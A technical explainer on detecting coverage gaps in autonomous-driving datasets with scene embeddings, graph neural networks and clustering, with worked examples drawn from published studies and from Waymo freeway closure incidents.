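# Finding coverage gaps in driving datasets with learned scene embeddings

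## What a coverage gap is and how a driving scene becomes a vector

A coverage gap is a kind of traffic situation that occurs on the road but is missing or too rare in a driving dataset. Developers of automated vehicles train neural networks on one part of their recorded driving and test them on another. Both parts come from a finite number of drives, so both have gaps. Learned scene embeddings are one way to find these gaps. A neural network turns each recorded situation into a list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers. Software then searches these lists for situations that one dataset contains and another lacks.

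The search therefore needs an assessed set, which is the training or test dataset whose coverage engineers want to check, and a reference set, which represents the traffic that the assessed set should cover. For example, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compares simulated traffic with traffic recorded in American cities, and a gap is anything in the recorded data that is missing or underrepresented in the simulated data.

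### Scenes, scenarios and the long tail

A scene is a snapshot of traffic at one moment: the road and its surroundings, the road users and their states, and the relations among them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, takes this definition from Ulbrich and colleagues (2015). Under this definition, only a simulated scene can be complete, because a real scene is always recorded from the viewpoint of particular observers, with errors and omissions. If the sensors miss a traffic cone, the recorded scene won't contain it, and later analysis can't recover it.

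A scenario is a sequence of scenes over several seconds, originally defined as "the temporal development between several scenes". In the scenario engineers call a cut-in, for example, a car is ahead in the next lane in the first scene, straddles the lane line in the second, and is directly in front in the third.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions its makers intend it to drive in, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day. A dataset only has to cover the ODD, so a shuttle that runs only on dry city streets needs no data from snowbound motorways. This limit is imprecise, though, because Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

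Within any ODD, a few kinds of situation make up most of the driving, and a great many others, known as the long tail, each occur very rarely. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, estimated the size of this tail in *WOD-E2E*. They ran an automated filter over 6,391,012 miles of the company's driving logs to find rare and difficult situations in categories such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. That is still some 2,000 miles, so a large fleet meets such situations regularly even though any single car seldom does.

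A construction closure on a freeway is one such configuration. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported for Fortune that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing the closure incident and another in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The freeway, the cones and a lane that carries traffic on other days are all familiar, and only their combination is rare.

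No public evidence shows that missing data caused these entries. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in June after similar events in April and May. According to the report, the cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. The report leaves the cause field blank and does not mention training data. A vehicle can mishandle a situation even when its training data include many examples of it.

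### Gaps in training data and gaps in test data

When training data has a gap, the model never learns the missing situation. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it receives, and a situation without examples contributes no error to reduce. How the network handles that situation then depends on what happens to carry over from others. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) lists rare manoeuvres in the public dataset nuScenes. The three-point turn appears in one evaluation scene and no training scenes. Pulling away after a full stop does occur in training, but in only 0.28% of the samples.

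A gap in the test data doesn't change the model, but it keeps developers from learning how the model handles the missing situation. If the three-point turn had appeared only in the training data, the test score would have been the same whether or not the model could perform one. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of the datasets that researchers commonly use to evaluate driving models, which consist mostly of uneventful driving. They cite studies in which a method scored well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using camera images. Developers can therefore learn little from such a test about how a model handles traffic.

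The two gaps often occur together. If developers split one collection of drives at random into training and test parts, a situation missing from the collection is missing from both parts, and a model that never learned it still gets a good score.

Filling a gap in training data usually takes many examples, while a handful of test examples may be enough to expose a failure. A handful is too few to estimate how often the failure occurs, however. For example, the single three-point turn in nuScenes yields 25 usable frames, but they all show the same manoeuvre on the same street. Filling a test gap also doesn't guarantee that a fault will show. Zhang and colleagues distinguish coverage of the possible scenarios from coverage of a system's weaknesses, and found that the papers they reviewed hardly discuss how the two relate.

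### Counting labels and parameter values

In the older way of measuring coverage, engineers choose factors such as weather, light, road type and speed, divide each into a few values, label every scene and tally the results in a table. An empty or nearly empty cell is a gap. The method is easy to explain and audit, and a requirement such as "at least 200 scenes at night in rain" is fairly unambiguous. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, coverage checks usually treat one factor at a time, or at most two or three together.

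The restriction is needed because the full set of combinations is too large to cover. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Driving one ten-second scenario for each would take about three years without a break, and an eleventh factor would multiply that time by five. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) rules out testing every combination for highly automated vehicles, even in simulation.

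Software testers partly solve this problem with combinatorial testing, which doesn't require every full combination, only that every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, occur in some test. *ComOpT* (2021), which describes a tool for testing driving software, illustrates the idea with weather, manoeuvre and road shape. If the first test is a straight drive on a straight road in sunshine, the tool proposes a U-turn at a T-junction in rain as the second. The second test shares no value with the first, so it covers three new pairs: rain with U-turn, rain with T-junction, and U-turn with T-junction.

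For the ten factors above, the saving is large. They form 45 pairs with 25 value combinations each, which gives 1,125 cells to fill, and each test fills 45. Taking three factors at a time gives 15,000 cells, and each test fills 120. Good test designs cover all the pairwise cells with a few dozen tests and all the three-way cells with a few hundred. The method works for generating tests in a simulator. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that ComOpT found numerous failures in Apollo, an open driving system.

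When used to judge a recorded dataset, combinatorial coverage guarantees only combinations of up to the chosen number of factors. A dataset may contain rain at night, roadworks at night and roadworks in rain, and so pass every pairwise check, but still have no rainy night with roadworks.

Many empty cells are also not real gaps. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025) examines 25,000 recorded scenarios using ten common labels, each either present or absent. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible label sets, only 69 appeared in the data. Some of the other 955 are impossible, some are possible but unimportant, and a few may be real gaps. The count alone can't be used to tell which are which. ComOpT lets engineers list impossible combinations by hand, but this again depends on someone thinking of them.

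Boundaries between values are another problem, because speed, distance and sun angle vary continuously. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a range of parameters allows infinitely many concrete scenarios, of which engineers can test only finitely many. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to sample exact values at random within each interval. This works for generating tests, but a count over recorded data still treats 49 and 51 km/h as different if the boundary between intervals is at 50.

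The most serious limit of a table is that it has columns only for what somebody thought to record. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in turning a verbal description of a scenario into a list of parameters. Influential factors go missing or are oversimplified, as when a model assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed. Traffic is also hard to fit into columns because one scene has three road users and the next has thirty, and what matters is often how they relate to each other.

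### From a scene to a vector

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns a scene or scenario into an embedding, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. The input may be a camera image, a list of road users with their positions and speeds, or a scene graph, in which nodes represent road users and edges represent relations such as following. Mühlenstädt and Bause use 192 numbers per scene, and Mütsch and colleagues use 128 per scenario, regardless of the scenario's duration or the number of vehicles. An earlier example from language processing is the 2013 model Word2Vec, which gave words vectors so that the distance between vectors measures the similarity between words.

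A single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name. There is no coordinate for rain. The information lies in the distances between embeddings, and two measures are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two coordinates to n:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares only the directions in which two vectors point from the origin:

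cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they are 2.8 units apart. Many encoders, including Mühlenstädt and Bause's, scale every embedding to length one. Then d² = 2 − 2cos, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

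The nearest neighbour of a scene is the stored scene whose embedding lies closest to its own. Clustering automatically divides embeddings into groups that lie close together. Some clustering methods assign every point to a group, while others, such as the HDBSCAN algorithm that Mütsch and colleagues apply, find crowded regions and leave isolated points out. To find gaps, an engineer can look up the nearest assessed scene for each reference scene, or cluster the two sets together and look for groups with, say, 400 reference scenes and two assessed ones.

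All of this depends on an encoder that places similar scenes close together. No one has labelled millions of pairs of scenes as similar or dissimilar, but contrastive learning can train the encoder without such labels. It makes two slightly altered copies of each scene. Mühlenstädt and Bause, for instance, add small random changes to speeds and distances and delete some of the relations between road users. The two copies form a positive pair, and a copy together with a different scene forms a negative pair. Training adjusts the encoder's weights in small steps so that the embeddings of positive pairs move closer together and those of negative pairs move apart. After many repetitions over many scenes, the encoder places small variations of the same situation near each other.

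The alterations determine which scenes the encoder treats as similar. Small changes in speed teach it to ignore small differences in speed. If an engineer also mirrored scenes left to right, the encoder would learn to place left and right turns together, which is a poor idea because only one of them crosses oncoming traffic. The negative pairs are also crude. In the contrastive version of their method, Mütsch and colleagues use any other scenario from the same training batch as a negative, so training sometimes pushes apart two traffic jams that a person could hardly distinguish.

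### Six scenes on a plane

This made-up example shows the whole calculation with two coordinates instead of 128. The assessed set has three scenes. A1, at (1, 1), shows a car following another on a freeway. A2, at (2, 1), shows the same in denser traffic. A3, at (6, 2), shows a left turn across oncoming cars. The reference set also has three scenes, and the table gives their Euclidean distances to the assessed scenes.

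| Reference scene | Position | To A1 | To A2 | To A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: following on a freeway | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| R2: left turn, pedestrian crossing | (6, 4) | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| R3: freeway lane closed by cones | (2, 6) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The nearest assessed scene is 1.0 away for R1, 2.0 away for R2 and 5.0 away for R3. Suppose an engineer counts a reference scene as covered if an assessed scene lies within a distance of 3. Then R3, the closed lane, is the only gap. With a threshold of 1.5, R2, the left turn with the pedestrian, is also a gap. With a threshold of 5.5 there are no gaps, and a report could truthfully state that the assessed set covers every reference scene.

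The right threshold for counting two scenes as the same depends on the purpose and cannot be determined from the geometry. A left turn with a pedestrian and one without may be interchangeable for a module that estimates lane positions, but not for one that decides when to brake.

### Reference set, representation and threshold

Every gap finding depends on three choices, and changing any of them changes the result in the example. The first is the reference set, which determines what can be missing. Without R3 among the reference scenes, the closed lane disappears from the analysis and the assessed set looks complete at a threshold of 3, even though no driving data has been added. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of rare situations called KITScenes LongTail, uses nuScenes as the reference for what is rare. Since 88%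 of scenarios are daytime recordings, driving at night counts as long tail. Compared with the logs of a taxi fleet that works mostly after dark, night driving would not be rare.

The representation consists of the encoder, its input and the distance measure. If a different encoder halved the vertical coordinate of all six points, the distance from the closed lane to A2 would shrink from 5.0 to 2.5, and the closed lane would no longer count as a gap at a threshold of 3. Thresholds therefore do not transfer from one encoder to another. If the points stayed the same but cosine similarity replaced Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbour of the left turn with the pedestrian would be the dense freeway traffic of A2 (0.99) instead of the other left turn (0.96).

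The input matters at least as much. Mühlenstädt and Bause give their encoder each road user's type and speed, whether it is at an intersection, whether it has just changed lanes, and the relations and distances between road users. The input doesn't include cones or weather, so a lane closure could affect the embedding only through how nearby vehicles move.

The threshold separates "covered" from "missing", and it often takes more than one number because a gap can also be a kind of scene that is present but too rare in the assessed set. When Mühlenstädt and Bause compare speeds within one type of traffic situation, they mark a speed range as a hole if its density is at least 0.5% in the reference data and the assessed data reach less than 15% of that density. A range with 4% in the reference set is therefore a hole if the assessed set has less than 0.6% there. At 0.7% it passes, although the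 traffic is hardly different. In KITScenes LongTail, whatever lies beyond the most common 80% of cumulative frequency is rare. Daytime driving alone makes up 88%, so night driving counts as rare, but it would count as ordinary if the threshold were 90%.

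## Grouping unlabelled traffic scenes with graph embeddings

Driving logs usually come without labels, so software has to group similar scenes before engineers can tell which kinds a dataset lacks. Early neural methods only scored how unusual a single recording was. Later methods computed an embedding for each recording and clustered the embeddings. Researchers then replaced the raw positions of vehicles with a graph of how road users relate to each other.

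### Autoencoders as forerunners

In *Estimating the Uniqueness of Test Scenarios*, Langner, Bach and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together. The encoder compresses a scenario into a short vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the scenario from that vector alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Because the vector is too short to hold every detail, the networks come to rely on patterns that recur in their training data, and they rebuild unfamiliar scenarios badly. In *Expert-LaSTS*, Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting rule that a scenario counts as unknown if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

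Such a score helps to keep a test database small. *Development and Implementation of a Concept for the Meta Description* (Pfeffer, He and Sax, 2020) proposed adding only new scenarios, because repeats are redundant. Pfeffer, He and Sax tried this on 925 km of simulated motorway driving and described each scene by six counts: the vehicles ahead of, level with and behind the test car, and those in the lane to its left, in its own lane and in the lane to its right. Two vehicles behind the car, one in the left lane and one in the right, give 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1. A lorry and a motorcycle in the same position produce identical counts, so an autoencoder given only these six numbers could not detect that motorcycles are missing.

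A reconstruction error also doesn't show what is unusual about a scenario. Two scenarios with the same high error may have nothing in common, and a busy scene may be harder to rebuild than an empty road even when busy scenes are frequent. To count kinds of scenario, engineers need the compressed vector itself. Harmening, Biloš and Günnemann (2020) used it as an embedding in *Deep Representation Learning and Clustering of Traffic Scenarios*. Their data came from BMW cars with automated driving functions, which sent the positions and speeds of the motorway traffic around them. The researchers cut these data into five-second scenarios, 42,000 for training and validation and 90,000 from a month later for testing. One of their two autoencoders placed the surrounding vehicles on a grid covering 15 m across the road and 60 m along it. The other took a list of the three closest vehicles at each moment.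 Both produced embeddings of 64 numbers.

To check the embeddings, Harmening and colleagues wrote simple rules that labelled about 19,500 of the test scenarios as the car overtaking (15,000), following a vehicle (3,000) or being overtaken (1,500). They then grouped the embeddings into three clusters and compared these with the labels using the V-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match. The two models averaged 0.77 and 0.76 over six training runs, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.18. The researchers suggest that the uneven class sizes explain this wide variation. The overtaking scenarios usually formed their own cluster, while the two smaller classes sometimes merged into one. Such merging is a problem when searching for gaps, because the merged cluster can look well filled even when one of its two manoeuvres is absent.

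### Traffic as a graph

Neither a grid nor a list of positions shows which vehicles are relevant to each other. A car 10 m away may be ahead in the same lane, or on a parallel road and irrelevant. Zipfl, Jarosch and Zöllner (2023), in *Traffic Scene Similarity*, therefore start from a scene graph, as their earlier paper *Self Supervised Clustering of Traffic Scenes using Graph Representations* (2022) did. Each road user is a node with a speed and a class (car, truck, pedestrian or bicycle). An edge is longitudinal if two road users share a lane, lateral if they are in parallel lanes, and intersecting if their lanes cross or merge. Each edge also has distances, such as the gap along the lane or the distance to the crossing point. Because a car may straddle two lanes, each relation has a certainty between 0 and 1.

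The graph leaves out absolute positions and road shape, so a queue at a German roundabout and one at an American junction have similar graphs, although their maps look very different.

The graph leaves out some traffic. *Scene to Scenario* (Zipfl, 2025), a dissertation that builds on the same graph, found that every recorded road user had a node in only 79.9% of scenes. The software drops any vehicle that is too far from a known lane. Sometimes the cause is a tracking error or a lane missing from the map, but it can also be unusual driving, such as a car passing an obstacle on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, so the dropped vehicles may include cases from the long tail. The method also skips scenes whose graphs have no edges, such as a single car alone at a junction, which Zipfl regards as a sensible filter for trivial cases.

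### Message passing and the triplet loss

A graph neural network turns the scene graph into an embedding by message passing. In each round, every node collects information from its neighbours and updates its own state:

vᵢ′ = γ( vᵢ , ⊕ⱼ m(vᵢ , vⱼ , eⱼᵢ) )

Here vᵢ is the current state of node i, vⱼ the state of a neighbour j, and eⱼᵢ the features of the edge between them. The function m computes one message per neighbour, the operator ⊕ combines the messages into one fixed-length vector, and γ produces the new state vᵢ′. The functions m and γ are small neural networks with learned weights.

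Suppose car C follows car B, which follows car A. After one round, C's state contains information about B's speed and the gap between them. In the second round, B passes on its updated state, which includes information about A, so C's state also contains information about a car it has no direct edge to. Zipfl and colleagues use two rounds. The network then adds up the states of all nodes and passes the sum through a few more layers, which output an embedding of 12 numbers. Because a sum can have any number of terms, the same network can process scenes with different numbers of road users.

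To train the model without labels, the researchers make an altered copy of each scene. They move the road users and then build a new graph, because random changes to a finished graph could describe traffic that can't exist. According to Zipfl, the software picks each road user with 50% probability and shifts its position and speed by random amounts with standard deviations of 1.5 m and 2 m/s. If two vehicles overlap after the shift, it draws again.

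If vehicles start in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, a random shift of this size carries the centre of about one in four moved vehicles across a lane line. Zipfl shows an example in which a car ahead in the same lane ends up ahead in the next one. Training still treats the two scenes as versions of the same situation, but engineers searching for cut-ins need an encoder that separates them.

Each training example is a triplet: the original scene or anchor, its altered copy, and a randomly chosen other scene. If s₀, s₊ and s₋ are their embeddings and d is the Euclidean distance, the triplet loss is

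L = max( d(s₀, s₊) − d(s₀, s₋) + M , 0 )

The margin M is 0.5, so the loss is zero once the other scene lies at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than the copy does. With distances of 0.4 to the copy and 0.6 to the other scene, the loss is 0.3, and training pulls the copy closer and pushes the other scene away. With distances of 0.4 and 2.9, the expression in the brackets is −2.0, so the loss is zero and this example causes no update.

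After training, the anchor's average distance on held-out scenes was 0.44 to its copy and 2.93 to the other scene, so a typical triplet no longer had any effect. Most random scenes are too different from the anchor to teach the encoder fine distinctions.

Wurst and colleagues instead choose their examples by rule. For each scenario, called the anchor, their software looks for one with the same road layout and route, one with the same layout but a different route, and one with a different layout. The model is then trained to place the first closest to the anchor and the third farthest away. The second is deliberately difficult because only its route distinguishes it from the anchor. The drawback is that experts again decide which differences matter. This version also considers only the road and the recording car's movement, so a pedestrian stepping out affects the result only if the car reacts.

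### Two tests of the embeddings

Zipfl and colleagues trained and tested on 9,306 scenes from INTERACTION, a public dataset of drone recordings, and held out a fifth of the scenes for testing. The scenes come from three roundabouts, two intersections and one merging lane in Germany and the United States. For 99.3% of the held-out scenes, the embedding of the altered copy was closer to the original's embedding than a random other scene's embedding was. The lowest rate at any of the six locations was 98.9%.

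This is a weak test. The evaluated scenes contain between 1 and 22 cars, so a random other scene will usually have a different number, while the altered copy usually keeps the original number. A program that only counted cars should therefore pass most of the comparisons. The test also repeats the training task on new examples from the same six places, and it doesn't measure whether two separately recorded scenes that a traffic expert would call alike end up close together. Mütsch and colleagues, whose models reach 99.99% on the same kind of comparison, call it a rather trivial criterion but a precondition for everything else.

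In the second test, Zipfl and colleagues checked what information the 12 numbers contain by training a small additional network to estimate properties of a scene from its embedding alone. The network estimated the number of cars with an average error of 0.77, where the average scene has 8.2 cars. For the average speed, the error was 0.64 m/s, with a mean of 4.3 m/s. The car count is easier to estimate because an encoder that adds up the states of all nodes tends to produce larger sums for scenes with more cars.

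The result for lateral relations, which connect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, is much poorer. Scenes average 0.24 lateral relations per car, and the estimate is off by 0.22. So the embeddings capture much about traffic density and speed but little about which vehicles are side by side. A dataset with no lane changes might look complete in the embedding space if its density and speeds match those of the reference set.

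When the researchers projected the embeddings onto a plane, scenes with one car formed a line, scenes with two cars formed a second line next to it, and so on up to about six cars. With more cars, the pattern disappeared. The researchers suspect that more crowded scenes allow more complex interactions and that separating them would take a more sophisticated model.

### Choosing the number of clusters

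To form groups, Zipfl and colleagues first reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and then merged neighbouring points step by step into larger clusters. This method needs a stopping point, for which they used the silhouette score. It compares each scene's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when clusters are compact and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. The average score rose with the number of clusters up to about 250, where it was roughly 0.75. The researchers chose 25 clusters, with a score of 0.617, so that they could examine them by hand. The coarser grouping is less work to read but can hide gaps, since a well-filled cluster may contain several finer groups, one of them empty.

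Many of the 25 clusters had a recognisable pattern. In one, the scenes had two vehicles driving one behind the other, other vehicles on a crossing lane, and one vehicle unconnected to the rest. Another contained scenes with long queues. Both clusters included scenes from different kinds of road, as the graph representation was meant to allow. Zipfl had trained an earlier version of the method on a single roundabout and found a cluster in which every scene contained a parked vehicle, although the input did not label vehicles as parked. Other clusters had no pattern that a person could recognise.

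In the same experiment, the clusters grouped scenes that follow each other in time. This grouping is correct, since traffic hardly changes within a fraction of a second, but it complicates counting. Thirty scenes in a cluster may be thirty separate events or three seconds of one event recorded ten times per second. An engineer who counts scenes instead of events will overlook coverage gaps in clusters where many scenes come from one event.

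Zipfl and colleagues mention finding gaps in training sets only as a possible application. They do not compare the set being assessed with a reference set, a step Mühlenstädt and Bause later took.

### Whole scenarios and training without negative examples

A single scene isn't enough to tell whether a car is changing lanes or has been straddling the line for a while, so Mütsch and colleagues turn whole scenarios into graphs. Each road user has one node per time step, and temporal edges link each node to the same road user's earlier nodes, by default up to four steps back. The graph also has nodes for road segments, up to 100 m beyond the scenario's boundaries. Other edges represent relations such as one vehicle being behind another or having to give way to it. Coordinates are relative to the middle of the traffic, so the same turn in two parts of a city produces similar input.

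Besides a contrastive version, the researchers trained one by bootstrapping, which needs no negative examples and so can't push two similar traffic jams apart. It works with two encoders of identical structure:

1. The software makes two altered versions of a scenario graph by deleting some edges and features and adding noise to others.
2. The online encoder computes an embedding of one version, and the target encoder computes an embedding of the other.
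3. A small network, the predictor, tries to predict the target's embedding from the online one.
4. Training changes the predictor and the online encoder to improve the prediction, while the target encoder stays fixed.
5. At every tenth step, the target encoder's weights move a little towards those of the online encoder.

The update in the last step is a moving average, θ_target ← τ·θ_target + (1 − τ)·θ_online, where θ denotes the weights and τ is a number close to 1. If the encoder gave every scenario the same embedding, the prediction would be perfect but the embeddings would be useless. The objective doesn't rule this out, but in practice the predictor and the slowly changing target prevent it.

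The researchers trained both versions on scenarios from Boston in nuPlan, a public dataset of driving logs, then tested whether a small classifier could predict ten of nuPlan's common labels, such as the start of a left turn, from the embeddings. With the bootstrapping version's embeddings, the classifier correctly labelled 59.9% of test scenarios from Boston, 47.7% from Pittsburgh and 34.1% from Singapore. With the contrastive version's, the figures were 44.7%, 41.2% and 28.9%.

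The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because a prediction counts as correct if it includes all the true labels, even if it also includes false ones. A classifier that always predicted all ten labels would score 100%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does penalise false labels, gives the same order, with 0.76, 0.56 and 0.49 for the bootstrapped embeddings. Mütsch and colleagues attach no importance to the absolute values, but take the result as evidence that the embeddings contain usable information about scenarios. They also point out that nuPlan assigns labels from the recording car's viewpoint, whereas their graph describes the whole scene.

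The decline from city to city matters more for a gap search. Part of the drop may occur because Singapore drives on the left and the graph's edges distinguish left from right, though the published results don't separate this from other differences between the cities. A reference set is most useful when it contains traffic that the assessed set lacks, but an encoder trained only on the assessed set produces its least informative embeddings for that traffic. Training the encoder on both sets together would reduce the problem.

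### Density-based clustering and the unassigned scenarios

Mütsch and colleagues grouped the embeddings with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. For each point it first determines the core distance, meaning the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is short in a crowd and long in an empty region. It then replaces the distance between any two points a and b with

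max( core(a), core(b), d(a, b) )

This moves isolated points even farther from everything else. HDBSCAN then links all points that lie within some limit of each other and gradually lowers the limit, so that a single connected group breaks into smaller and smaller ones. When a piece with fewer points than the minimum cluster size breaks off, its points drop out. HDBSCAN keeps the remaining groups that persist over the widest range of limits and leaves all other points unassigned. The older method DBSCAN, which Zipfl used for the single roundabout, uses one fixed limit and therefore works less well on data that are dense in some regions and sparse in others.

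The minimum cluster size has a large effect on the result. The table gives the figures for both training methods. "Label fit" is the share of assigned scenarios that have the most common label in their cluster. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives these scenarios as a share of all scenarios.

| Minimum size | Training | Clusters | Unassigned | Label fit | Label fit, all scenarios |
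|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bootstrapping | 1,724 | 36.9% | 83.3% | 53% |
| 5 | Contrastive | 1,346 | 44.0% | 81.3% | 46% |
| 25 | Bootstrapping | 74 | 71.4% | 44.2% | 13% |
| 25 | Contrastive | 68 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 18% |

The label fit at a minimum size of 5 is high partly because the clusters are small. They have nine members on average, if the clustering covered all 25,000 scenarios, and one label more easily suits most members of a smaller cluster. Clusters with a single member would reach 100%. Mütsch and colleagues considered 1,724 clusters unmanageable and preferred a minimum size of 25 because it gives about as many clusters as there are label combinations in the data (69). This makes the result easier to compare with the labels, but it ties the grouping to a list that embeddings are supposed to go beyond.

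The bootstrapped encoder predicted labels better, but the contrastive one formed more compact clusters (silhouette score 0.58 versus 0.38) and left fewer scenarios unassigned at a minimum cluster size of 25. Label prediction is therefore a poor guide to which encoder suits a cluster-based gap search.

With the preferred setting, more than two thirds of the scenarios belong to no cluster. Mütsch and colleagues interpret these as normal driving without distinctive features, a blend of several types. That is plausible if ordinary driving spreads thinly and evenly between the clearer manoeuvres, but one would expect the most common situations to form the densest regions. The visual inspection they describe covers samples from the clusters, which included left turns, stops at traffic lights and drives along straight roads, so it can't show what the unassigned scenarios are.

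Judging by their own figures, the explanation seems to cover only part of the group. When the minimum cluster size falls from 25 to 5, the unassigned share drops from 71.4% to 36.9%. So at least 34.5% of all scenarios, about 8,600 if the clustering covered the whole dataset, are unassigned at a minimum of 25 but have enough close neighbours to belong to a cluster at a minimum of 5.

Rare scenes may not get a cluster of their own. Suppose the reference set contains twelve lane closures and the assessed set contains none. With a minimum cluster size of 25, the twelve can't form a cluster, however similar they are. They are either left unassigned, along with thousands of uneventful drives, or included in a larger cluster of other scenes. An engineer who compares the two sets cluster by cluster will miss this gap, although the search is meant to find gaps like it.

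A minimum size of 5 would let the lane closures form their own cluster. The large number of clusters matters less here than it did for Mütsch and colleagues, who wanted a readable catalogue. Software can compare the counts in 1,724 clusters, and a person needs to look only at the lopsided ones. But small clusters can also be lopsided by chance. If two equally large datasets come from the same traffic, a cluster of five scenarios has a 1 in 32 chance of containing none from the assessed set. A thousand such clusters would produce about 31 false gaps.

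Nearest-neighbour distances can be used to examine the unassigned scenarios separately. An ordinary scenario that falls between two clusters should have many others at a moderate distance, while an unusual one should have none nearby. This only works if the encoder places unusual scenarios away from the rest, which it may not do if its training data contained few of them.

### From clusters to test cases

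Clustering alone doesn't show which groups of scenes are worth testing. A missing kind of tight merge may be much more urgent than a missing kind of slow, sparse traffic. Zipfl ranks the clusters by simulating what could happen next in their scenes.

The starting point is a recorded scene, which the dissertation calls a seed-scene. A simulator assigns each road user one of six driver models at random: a moderate driver, a risky one, one who keeps a constant speed as if distracted, one who brakes hard, and two models that learned their behaviour from recordings. It then plays out three seconds of traffic. With 11 road users, the average in the dataset, there are 6¹¹ or about 360 million possible assignments, so Zipfl simulates a random sample of 385. This number follows from the usual formula for estimating a proportion to within five percentage points at 95% confidence:

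n = 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

For each of these futures, the software calculates several measures of danger, including the distance between vehicles, with a threshold of 5 m, and the time to collision, with a threshold of 1.5 s. Time to collision is how long a following vehicle would take to hit the one ahead if both kept their speed. The criticality potential of a scene is the percentage of its simulated futures that cross the threshold. The recorded outcome was a poor guide to this percentage, since small changes in behaviour often led to much more or much less dangerous outcomes.

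The criticality potential of the 32 clusters, averaged over the scenes in each cluster and over all measures, ranged from 42% down to 5.4%. The highest-ranked cluster contains crowded scenes, including a left turn close in front of a fast oncoming vehicle, while the lowest contains scenes with a few slow road users. Developers could use such a ranking to decide which gap to fill first.

Crowded scenes rank higher partly because a scene counts as critical if any pair of vehicles crosses the threshold, and 5 vehicles form 10 pairs while 20 form 190. The distance measure also flags cars that drive side by side while merging, which drivers normally regard as harmless. One scene in the top cluster scored high because a simulation flaw made a vehicle parked off the road collide with others as it tried to drive back into its lane.

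An average can also hide large differences within a cluster. Zipfl found that clusters at either end of the ranking are fairly uniform, while those in the middle often contain individual scenes with a very high potential alongside harmless ones. One cluster with an average of 15% has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points (a variance of 509). Developers who tested only a few scenes from it could easily miss the dangerous ones.

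The scores also depend on the driver models. When Zipfl retrained one of the six models on the 150 most critical scenes, the criticality potential for distance rose by 3.8 points on average, and the number of simulated collisions increased from 5,633 to 5,791. The models follow lanes and mostly obey the rules, and the simulator adds no new road users after the simulation starts. A child running out from behind a parked van therefore never appears in the simulated futures, and Zipfl lists such rare events as a limitation of the method.

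## Comparing simulated with real traffic: CARLA and Argoverse 2

Simulators produce test traffic cheaply, but that traffic may lack situations that are common on real roads. Mühlenstädt and Bause looked for such gaps by comparing 2,050 scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (the assessed set), with 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded traffic (the reference set). They first counted hand-defined traffic patterns in both sets. They then trained an encoder on both and examined its embedding space, intending to use the gaps found by counting patterns as ground truth for the embeddings.

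### The two sources

The real scenes come from the motion forecasting part of Argoverse 2, which is meant for predicting where road users will go next. It holds 250,000 recordings of 11 seconds each from six American cities. Argo AI's test cars tracked the road users around them, and the recordings contain each road user's position, speed and heading ten times per second.

The researchers' script for the simulated scenes places 20 to 60 vehicles on one of six CARLA maps and lets them drive, also for 11 seconds per scene. The vehicles differ in preferred speed, following distance and readiness to change lanes, and some slow down at random. The graph of a scene describes a single moment. Its only information about movement is the speeds and a mark on each road user that has changed lanes since the previous time step.

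A random script isn't designed to reproduce traffic in Austin or Miami, so large gaps were likely, and finding them is a fairly easy test for any method. Developers who have already tuned their simulated traffic need a method that detects much smaller differences.

### Discovering and pruning relations

The software builds each graph in two phases. The discovery phase uses the lane map to find, for every road user, the others that are ahead, behind, in a neighbouring lane or in an oncoming lane, and stores the path length to each. The pruning phase deletes relations that other relations already imply.

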